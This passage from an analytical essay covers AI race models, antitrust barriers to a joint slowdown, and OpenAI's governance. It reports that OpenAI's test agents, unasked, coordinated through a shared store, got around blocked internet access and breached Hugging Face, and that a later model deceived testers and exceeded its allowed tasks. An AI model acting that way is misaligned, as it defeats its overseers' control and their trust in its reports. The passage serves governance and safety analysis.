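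But v rises with wealth, because a rich person has a more comfortable life to lose and benefits less from an extra dollar. How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. For an owner who consumes a thousand times as much as the average American, v is about 13 if γ is 1, and the owner should refuse the launch. If γ is 2, v is about 7,000, and the owner should refuse any risk above roughly 1 in 70,000. Jones concludes that rich people should be much less willing to gamble on AI than poor people. This is one of the better arguments that billionaire owners could make the world safer.

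This argument applies only to dangers that the owners expect to share. A pandemic or a financial collapse might cost the world $100 trillion and leave the owners alive. Owners can also underestimate the risk, and many want things other than consumption, such as fame, power or a place in history. A billionaire who would gain very little from another mansion may still place great value on being the first to build a superhuman AI.

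Longer life is another possible reward. In a second model, Jones assumed that AI would raise growth from 2% to 10% a year at the price of a single risk of extinction, and calculated the highest risk that a planner acting for everyone should accept:

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth, and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, consumption can only make a life so good, so with γ at 2 even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%. Extra years of life have no such limit in the model. When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing. Stevenson and Wolfers found this pattern for life satisfaction, so the very high figures in the top row are not absurd.

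These figures make the gap between companies and society look smaller than the first example did. Population size cancels out of Jones's equation because everyone gets the same gain and runs the same risk, so a selfish person and a selfless planner would make the same choice. In the launch, though, the gains are very unequal. The company's $100 billion is about $12 per person on earth, and almost nobody would accept a 1% chance of death for $12. An owner's fear of death would stop the launch only if it outweighed the owner's much larger reward.

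Future generations also count for little in an owner's fear of death. When Jones gave the future more weight, assuming that AI made consumption infinite and γ was 2, the acceptable risk fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. It rose to 91% if AI also halved the death rate, because future people would live longer too. He notes that his method treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, which many people would reject.

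His planner also cannot choose to wait for a safer AI. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added the option to pause, and a correction to its code in August 2025 showed that pausing is sometimes the best choice. Unlike the planner, a company that pauses has to worry that its rivals will go ahead, and a rival's AI can kill the company's owners as easily as their own AI can.

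### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry as a simple game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

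A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team does not mind who wins when e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Take two teams that know nothing about either side's capability and have chosen the same safety level, and suppose that one of them lowers its safety by a small amount, ε:

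- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, so it gains εse/μ.
- It had a one-half chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, so it loses ε/2.

The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

s = μ/(2e).

If μ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of one-half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity, e, returns the teams to complete safety. With n teams the formula becomes s = μ/(en), so five teams with μ and e still at 1 face an 80% chance of disaster. Each of the five has only a one-fifth chance of winning, so each worries less about the consequences of winning with an unsafe AI.

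This result does not depend on limited liability. In the race model, every team loses everything in a disaster, but teams still cut corners because a careful team would lose to a careless one and face the danger anyway. The model therefore weakens the argument that owners will be careful because a catastrophe would kill them too.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team always wins. It takes just enough risk to stop the next team from trying to overtake it. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so disaster is most likely when the race is close. When e is 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a 70% chance of disaster, and a lead of 1 or more removes the risk.

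The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | μ | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 50% | 80% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 67% | 83% |
| Nobody's capability | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 10 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 10 | 9.7% | 22% |

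Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is the fifth row, where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. AI developers publish benchmark scores and sell their models to one another's engineers, so they probably know too much about their rivals for this exception to apply.

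### Later models and an experiment

In the 2013 game, each team chooses its safety level only once, but real companies can watch a rival and react. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models this with two firms that continually choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) while safety research advances in the background. The danger depends on how far the leading firm has moved beyond what safety research can handle.

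When the danger is low, two firms that start level cannot sustain a joint slowdown. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and slowing down are both stable, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favour slowing down, but a race remains possible even when safety research almost keeps pace with the firms. Public promises and outside inspection could matter a good deal because they change what rivals expect.

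An earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), assumes that the risk falls on the unsafe developer itself. Taking precautions requires extra resources and slows development. In a short race, developers who ignore safety tend to win, which leaves society worse off. In a long race, society sometimes benefits from more risk-taking, so a regulator who always demands caution can do harm. That conclusion is less convincing for catastrophes, which would hurt everyone.

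People behave somewhat like the firms in these models. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The result is only suggestive, because the players were not running companies and could not cause a real disaster.

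The race model also omits how faster development hinders safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that researchers learn about safety by studying the best AI systems available at the time. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it, and they will have learned less by the time they face a dangerous one.

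Researchers disagree about whether secrecy makes an AI race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues found in their model that the danger is lower when companies don't know their rivals' capabilities, though they accept that secrecy makes trust harder to build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats secrecy as one of the harms of racing, because the public cannot debate risks it doesn't know about. An inspector who sees everything but tells rivals only whether a company is keeping its promises might provide most of the benefits of both secrecy and openness.

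### Breaking up a dominant developer

Campaigners against corporate power often want governments to break up the largest technology companies. This could make matters worse if racing is the main danger. Two halves of a dominant developer would have similar staff, computers and plans, so they would be in the kind of close race that is dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. They recommend encouraging teams to merge, and say that dividing a team could help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams somehow forgot each other's capabilities.

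The unilateralist's curse also suggests that the risk rises with the number of developers. If five developers each have a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 41%.

A single developer would face less pressure to hurry, but it would be less safe than the model implies. The model assumes that the only drawback of caution is falling behind rivals, so a team with no rivals would always choose complete safety. A real monopolist would still save money by testing less, and would bear only a small part of the damage from most disasters. It would also face fewer checks, because there would be no rival companies to find its mistakes, hire its unhappy employees or give regulators a point of comparison. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that a single developer might also be able to decide what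 happens next for the whole world.

Regulators need to consider how close the race is as well as how many companies are in it. Breaking up a developer whose nearest rival is years behind would create a race, whereas adding a sixth company to five equal ones would change much less. Merging the leaders would also leave many other developers working. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries.

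Private fortunes can also add competitors. In March 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter that asked AI developers to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and a few months later he announced xAI. Few people could have paid for a new frontier AI developer, so without very large fortunes there might have been one fewer competitor, unless ordinary investors had supplied the money.

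### Promises to slow down in 2026

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, but it dropped that promise when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the race model's prediction that a leading team able to see its rivals will be cautious in proportion to its lead. Critics of self-regulation would also expect this outcome, since Anthropic removed the promise before it became expensive to keep.

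Anthropic had a serious argument for the change. In an essay published around June 2026, its research institute said that a pause by one company would only change who was in front. It offered to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the essay asked for an agreement among several well-funded developers in several countries, with rules on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. These conditions are sensible, but no company can meet them alone, so the offer committed Anthropic to very little.

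In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities, though not a halt. He did so because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster but not a global catastrophe as defined earlier, but he expected the potential damage to keep growing.

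His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because current models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough that researchers can study them to learn how dangerous behaviour arises. Anthropic committed only to using outside evaluators. Evaluators alone don't slow development, but they would let rivals check on one another, and a joint slowdown could hardly last without such checks.

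OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised the same access for evaluators. His company also paused some of its training that summer and autumn after security failures. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would do little about the dangers Amodei described, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own tests, and a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

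The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, and that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI. The accord that Trump and six executives signed later that month contains no limit on speed.

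Some critics doubt that the companies should set the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the plan would protect large companies from newcomers, and says that Anthropic will pay one of its evaluators, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. The leading company does benefit if everyone slows down while it is ahead. But its restraint also matters most, so a plan that suited no leader would be unlikely to succeed. It is harder to defend using an evaluator that depends on the company for so much money.

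### Competition law

A joint slowdown may also be illegal in the United States under the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm, but they usually treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever the reason. Felstead argues that a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would promise not to develop or release products.

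Courts may not accept safety as a defence for agreements that limit competition. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company that loses an antitrust case could have to pay three times the damage it caused.

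The legal risk of a pause also depends on its design. A company that stops on its own is safe because it has agreed to nothing. The risk is greater if companies hire the same auditor and each promises to stop when a test goes badly, and greatest if they make a formal agreement with each other. A pause works because of features such as firm commitments, inspection and penalties for cheating, but a plaintiff would use those same features to prove an illegal agreement.

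By October 2026, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The quoted term came from Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who enforced competition law under President Biden, also see no need for an exemption, and Kanter says the law already allows genuine cooperation on safety.

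The officials are probably right about sharing information on security flaws, but less convincing about an agreement to delay new models. Mondaq notes that the government's 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which officials cite as a precedent, doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate their pace of development or release dates. Federal officials also cannot stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit that accuses leading AI developers of coordinating to slow progress.

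Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes a narrower proposal, a bill that two Democrats and two Republicans introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026. The bill would protect companies that share information or jointly delay a model because of listed dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a serious loss of human control. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a joint delay, and prove in court that they had acted in good faith and only to reduce the danger. The article supports the bill, and its writers' institute advised the sponsors.

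Those safeguards reduce much of the worry about cartels, but they may make the protection too uncertain to use. A leading company nearly always profits when its rivals slow down, so it could struggle to prove that safety was its only purpose. The bill would also leave each company free to refuse. A law requiring every frontier AI developer to stop at a stated level of danger would avoid both problems, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Amodei wrote that regulation of all American frontier developers would work best. Competition law is therefore an obstacle mainly because Congress has not acted.

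### Bostrom's case for wide ownership

Nick Bostrom, who co-developed the race model, later proposed a different way to reduce hostility between competitors. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) suggests that one or more companies develop AGI under government safety rules and sell shares to people, funds and governments worldwide. Even a rival government could buy shares, perhaps up to 20%. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company or impose special taxes on it, but could still forbid an unsafe product or stop development until the company met the government's standards.

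In the race model, shared ownership lowers e. A Chinese state fund that owned part of an American developer would lose less if that developer won, so the Chinese government would have less reason to take risks to win the race. Bostrom says only that investment may reduce rivals' willingness to race. He also thinks that property law is more reliable than a new institution built in a hurry, and that his plan is more realistic than most because it is "basically the status quo" with improvements.

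Wide ownership could also narrow the gap between private and social losses. A founder whose fortune is in one AI company gains a great deal from its success. A pension fund that owns a small piece of every large company has a financial reason to prefer caution, because it would lose on all its other shares if a disaster wrecked the world economy, though it would still ignore harm to people who own nothing.

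Bostrom argues that this plan would be fairer than an American government project. He puts the Gini coefficient for world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the figure would be about 0.96. He admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his plan, but says they would have even less under most realistic alternatives.

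This comparison measures who would get the money more than who would make the decisions. Bostrom's example includes ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares, some for founders, with 1,000 votes each. If 1% of a company's shares were special and the rest ordinary, the owners of the special shares would have 91% of the votes. He says the numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely too. Founders have strong reasons to resist that, and Musk still runs SpaceX even though anyone can now buy its shares.

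He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. In the one-company version, a company could buy its competitors with the government's help and a waiver from competition law. It could then refuse to sell a harmful product without a rival selling it instead. With several companies, the pressure to race would remain, though shared owners might reduce it.

The promise not to nationalise is the riskiest part of the plan. It reassures investors, and it might prevent a president from seizing a very powerful technology. But it takes away a government's last means of removing a company's leaders, and fines or bans may not be enough against a company whose AI has become more capable than its regulators.

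## Who controls OpenAI

If governments leave AI development in private hands, as Bostrom proposes, much depends on whether a company's legal structure can restrain the people who run it. OpenAI has had three legal structures since 2015. Under all three, the board of a nonprofit has had final legal authority, so the company's history is a test of how much that authority restrains its leaders in practice.

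### From charity to capped profit

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, with pledges of $1 billion, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*. The nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors chose their own successors. Its legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. In Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are everyone on earth.

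By 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors would give. It created a for-profit subsidiary and capped investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board still controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission.

### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Some of them were also uneasy about how little they knew of his investments in other companies, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). The four had the legal right to dismiss him without any investor's consent.

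Within days Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many had a financial reason, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board.

If the directors had held out, they would probably have kept control of a company with few staff left. Most employees would have carried on the same work at Microsoft, an investor that already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology and was not bound by OpenAI's mission. The board had no legal power to stop employees from resigning or Microsoft from hiring them.

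But this was an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous project. The directors gave employees hardly any explanation, and a law firm hired by OpenAI later concluded that they had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. A board with clear evidence of a particular danger might have kept the support of more employees.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI's managers then tried to end the nonprofit's control of the company. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain, their original plan would have made OpenAI an ordinary public benefit corporation, alongside an entirely separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety. Directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and OpenAI changed the plan.

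The final version of October 2025 turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. It also abolished the cap on profits. In return OpenAI accepted conditions, which appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

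- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. It has this power through a special class of shares, which it can give up only by its own choice.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds.
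- The chair of that committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

| | Who chose the directors | Who could stop a release | Who could profit | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, 2015 | The existing directors | The board | No owners; staff drew salaries | The charitable mission |
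| Capped profit, 2019 | The nonprofit's existing directors | The nonprofit's board | Investors and staff, up to a cap | The mission, ahead of profit |
| After November 2023 | A reconstituted nonprofit board | The same board, with a safety committee from 2024 | Investors and staff, up to a cap | The mission, ahead of profit |
| Public benefit corporation, October 2025 | The foundation, whose directors choose their own successors | The company's managers and directors, or the foundation's safety committee | Shareholders, without a cap | The mission alone on safety; otherwise a balance between the mission, shareholders and others affected |

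Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. He overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, although Altman was reinstated within days. The overlap between the two boards is a better reason to doubt the nonprofit's control. Within a year of the deal, the foundation needed only two directors who did not also sit on the company's board. Directors who sit on both boards supervise themselves, and Altman was one of them when the new structure began.

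Without the attorneys general, OpenAI would have had no nonprofit overseeing it and no outside committee able to halt a release. Their intervention is the clearest case so far of public officials changing who controls a frontier AI developer. They had this power only because OpenAI began as a charity, and would not have had it over a company like Meta.

### Ownership and Altman's missing shares

Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and the foundation about 26% (Pritchard, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, 2026). Employees and other investors own most of the rest. Both percentages date from the recapitalisation, and a $122 billion funding round in spring 2026 has probably reduced them. Microsoft's stake is as large as the foundation's, but it does not let Microsoft appoint any directors.

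The foundation's shares and its rights to receive more were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation gave away about $41 million that year. Brockman testified in court that his own stake was worth $30 billion and had cost him nothing, according to Celebrity Net Worth's *Why Does Everyone EXCEPT Sam Altman Own Equity In OpenAI?*. A leaked list of shareholders lists Altman's holding as "TBD".

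Altman runs one of the most valuable companies in the world without directly owning any of it. Business Today reports that his salary in 2024 was $66,000. A wealth tax on OpenAI shares would cost him nothing and would not change his authority.

Altman can still gain from OpenAI's decisions because he has stakes in hundreds of start-ups, some of which do business with the company. He proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company he has held shares in since 2014. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous valuation. Altman took no part in the formal decision, but his push for the investment made some employees uneasy. His financial interest would at least have been easier to see if he had held ordinary shares in OpenAI.

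### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he asked for $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and the reversal of the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI replied that Musk had agreed years earlier that it would need a for-profit arm, and that he now owned a competitor.

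In May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. A question about competition law remained open, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026).

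So no court has decided whether OpenAI broke its charitable promises. Few private individuals could have afforded such a case, and the one who brought it stood to gain from weakening a rival. That leaves enforcement to the attorneys general, who have agreed not to object to the restructuring. California agreed on the condition that OpenAI had given it complete and accurate information, so the state could reopen the matter if the company had hidden something important.

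### The breach of Hugging Face

The first signs of trouble came two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In May and June the company was training several research models that it did not intend to release. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents in Artifactory, a software store that the test machines shared. Agents came to use the store as a message board, and by 26 May one had found a way to reach the internet through it, although OpenAI had blocked their access.

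An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a store outage in early July did not understand what the agents had been doing. Staff rebuilt the store, which happened to wipe the message board, and restarted the tests. The agents soon had a new board. They were working on 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some agents began to look for the answers on other companies' systems. On 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers and collected credentials for its databases and code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected the two events the next day.

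Although the breach was far from a global catastrophe, OpenAI called it a "warning shot" because the agents had bypassed technical controls, worked together and done damage that no human had ordered. The company already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

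An outside inspector who insisted on monitoring every test might have prevented the attack. It is less certain that an inspector would have known to insist on this, since OpenAI's own experts had focused monitoring on training runs and employees' use of models, which they thought were the most dangerous activities.

### Who ordered the pauses

OpenAI first stopped its research models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer.

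A second reason for caution was GPT-6 Astra, a new model that was not involved in the breach. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, which under the company's own safety framework meant slowing development until it had stronger safeguards. The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the critical rating and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra two days later, with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted.

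In late September OpenAI halted training of its top models on tasks that involve external tools. It also shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always disclose what it had done and went beyond the tasks it was allowed to do. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision.

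None of OpenAI's three posts from August and September names the person or committee that ordered a pause or approved a restart. They use "we" throughout and never mention the foundation's safety committee. The committee may have been closely involved, but the public cannot tell. The most specific rule is that the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. After the breach, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run or approve a restart, which suggests that the old rules were unclear.

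Nobody outside the company appears to have had the power to order any of these steps. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the government of its plans to delay Astra, and federal officials were still working out how to review new models (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). California's attorney general has a right to regular meetings with the company and 21 days' notice of certain changes in its structure, but he has no right to stop a model. He could sue if directors ignored their duty to put safety first, but a lawsuit takes much longer than training a model.

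Since January 2026, California's AI law, SB 53, has also allowed the state's attorney general to seek a fine of up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. OpenAI therefore had some legal reason to slow Astra down once it suspected a critical rating. But the fine is small, and the company wrote the framework, carried out the tests and judged the results.

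The foundation's committee is the only body with an explicit power to halt a release against the managers' wishes. That power would not have prevented the July breach, because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. The committee must also approve the company's actions on safety, which may include training. But its chair is entitled to the information the company's directors receive, so a warning that never reached them, such as the one in late May, could easily have failed to reach him too.

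### Responsible managers or lucky discretion

The case for trusting OpenAI's managers is stronger than the industry's critics usually acknowledge. OpenAI delayed its most valuable research while rivals were close behind and while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Monitoring alone now requires roughly 20% more computing power on top of what the monitored work uses. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that computing for the investigation had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The best evidence is the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, which no new law required and which came when the launch was only weeks away.

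But the company also had commercial reasons to act. Customers will not pay for an agent that lies about its work, and OpenAI already had a less deceptive version on sale. The August pause followed an attack that the victim had made public. Reputation also mattered. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed its planned safeguards. By early September, Anthropic had paused some training after its own security failures, and Fortune (2026) described the two companies as competing to look more attentive to safety.

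The managers may well have acted responsibly, but safety still depended on their discretion. The people who decided to stop in August also decided when it was safe to start again. The events of 2026 do not show what they would do if a dangerous flaw were secret, a rival were about to overtake them and carrying on would harm only other people. A public authority with the power to halt training would matter most in that situation, though it could be slow or badly informed. The fairest conclusion from 2026 is that OpenAI's managers stopped several times when nobody could make them, after missing a warning that might have made the first pause unnecessary.

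### Trustees and founders

Anthropic has a different safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. Unlike most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors, they do not run the company they supervise. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so investors could in principle remove the safeguard if it cost them too much money.

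Meta and SpaceX have founders whom nobody can outvote. Both companies have dual-class shares, which give founders extra votes, as in Bostrom's example. If a founder owns a fraction *x* of a company in shares with ten votes each, and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder's portion of the votes is

10x / (10x + 1 − x).

Mark Zuckerberg owns about 14% of Meta, which gives him roughly 60% of the votes. With shares like his, a founder needs only a little over 9% of the company for a majority of the votes. Musk had about 42% of SpaceX's shares and 79% of its votes in 2025, before the company went public.

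The directors of Meta or SpaceX could not have fired their chief executive, as OpenAI's board did in 2023, because the founder could have replaced them. A founder with that much control can also order a costly pause and ignore shareholders who complain, which is the main argument in favour of such control. But the company's decisions then depend on one person's judgement. At OpenAI, a reckless chief executive would at least have to keep the support of the board and the staff.

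### Selling shares to the public

OpenAI filed for a public share offering in June 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) describes a post in which Altman argued that AI should be broadly distributed rather than controlled by a handful of companies or governments. A share offering would spread the profits more widely, but buyers would get no say in appointing the directors. The American Bazaar's *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake ahead of planned IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. The government would also get no say in appointing the directors unless the foundation agreed to give it one.

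Critics fear that a falling share price would make managers less willing to delay a product. Altman has said that the mission will come first and that if the price drops, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). That is easier for him to say than for his colleagues. If Brockman's stake is still worth $30 billion, a 10% fall would cost him $3 billion on paper. Employees with shares would face the same pressure, which matters because employees decided who ran the company in 2023.

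There is also a safety argument for going public. A listed company must publish audited accounts and tell investors about serious risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Delaware law also makes it easier to enforce the duties of a public benefit corporation once its shares trade on an exchange. Before then, shareholders need 2% of the shares, worth about $17 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, to sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit. After listing, they need only $2 million worth. But a shareholder could also use this right to sue directors for giving too little weight to profit.

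Outlook Business notes that Reuters has listed OpenAI's nonprofit governance among investors' concerns about the offering. If investors press the foundation to give up its special shares, the foundation's own directors will decide, and most of them may also sit on the company's board. California's attorney general would get 21 days' notice and would have to go to court to stop the directors.

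## Starlink in Ukraine and privately funded solar geoengineering

Ukraine's troops depended on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, so in 2022 Musk had to decide how far to help them attack the forces of Russia, a nuclear power. Solar geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet by reflecting sunlight, could one day let a company or a rich person change the climate for everyone. In both cases a private owner could make a decision that normally belongs to governments, whereas OpenAI's managers were deciding about their own product.

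### The request over Crimea

Early in the war, a cyberattack disrupted the satellite network Ukraine was using, and Starlink soon replaced it. Walter Isaacson wrote in his biography *Elon Musk* (2023) that in September 2022 Musk secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol lost their connection and washed ashore. Operators use satellite antennas to steer such drones and watch video of their targets, as Sidharth Kaushal explained in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025).

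Musk disputed this account. He said Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had only refused an emergency request to extend it there. Isaacson accepted the correction. Musk later said that American sanctions barred SpaceX from serving Crimea without the US government's approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from President Biden to turn the service on.

Musk does not dispute his motive, which was to avoid making SpaceX complicit in a major escalation. He thought Ukraine meant to sink most of the fleet at anchor. According to Isaacson, the Russian ambassador in Washington had told Musk that an attack on Crimea would bring a nuclear response. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, replied in 2023 that Musk had saved ships that later fired missiles at Ukrainian cities, killing civilians, including children.

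### The shutdown over Kherson

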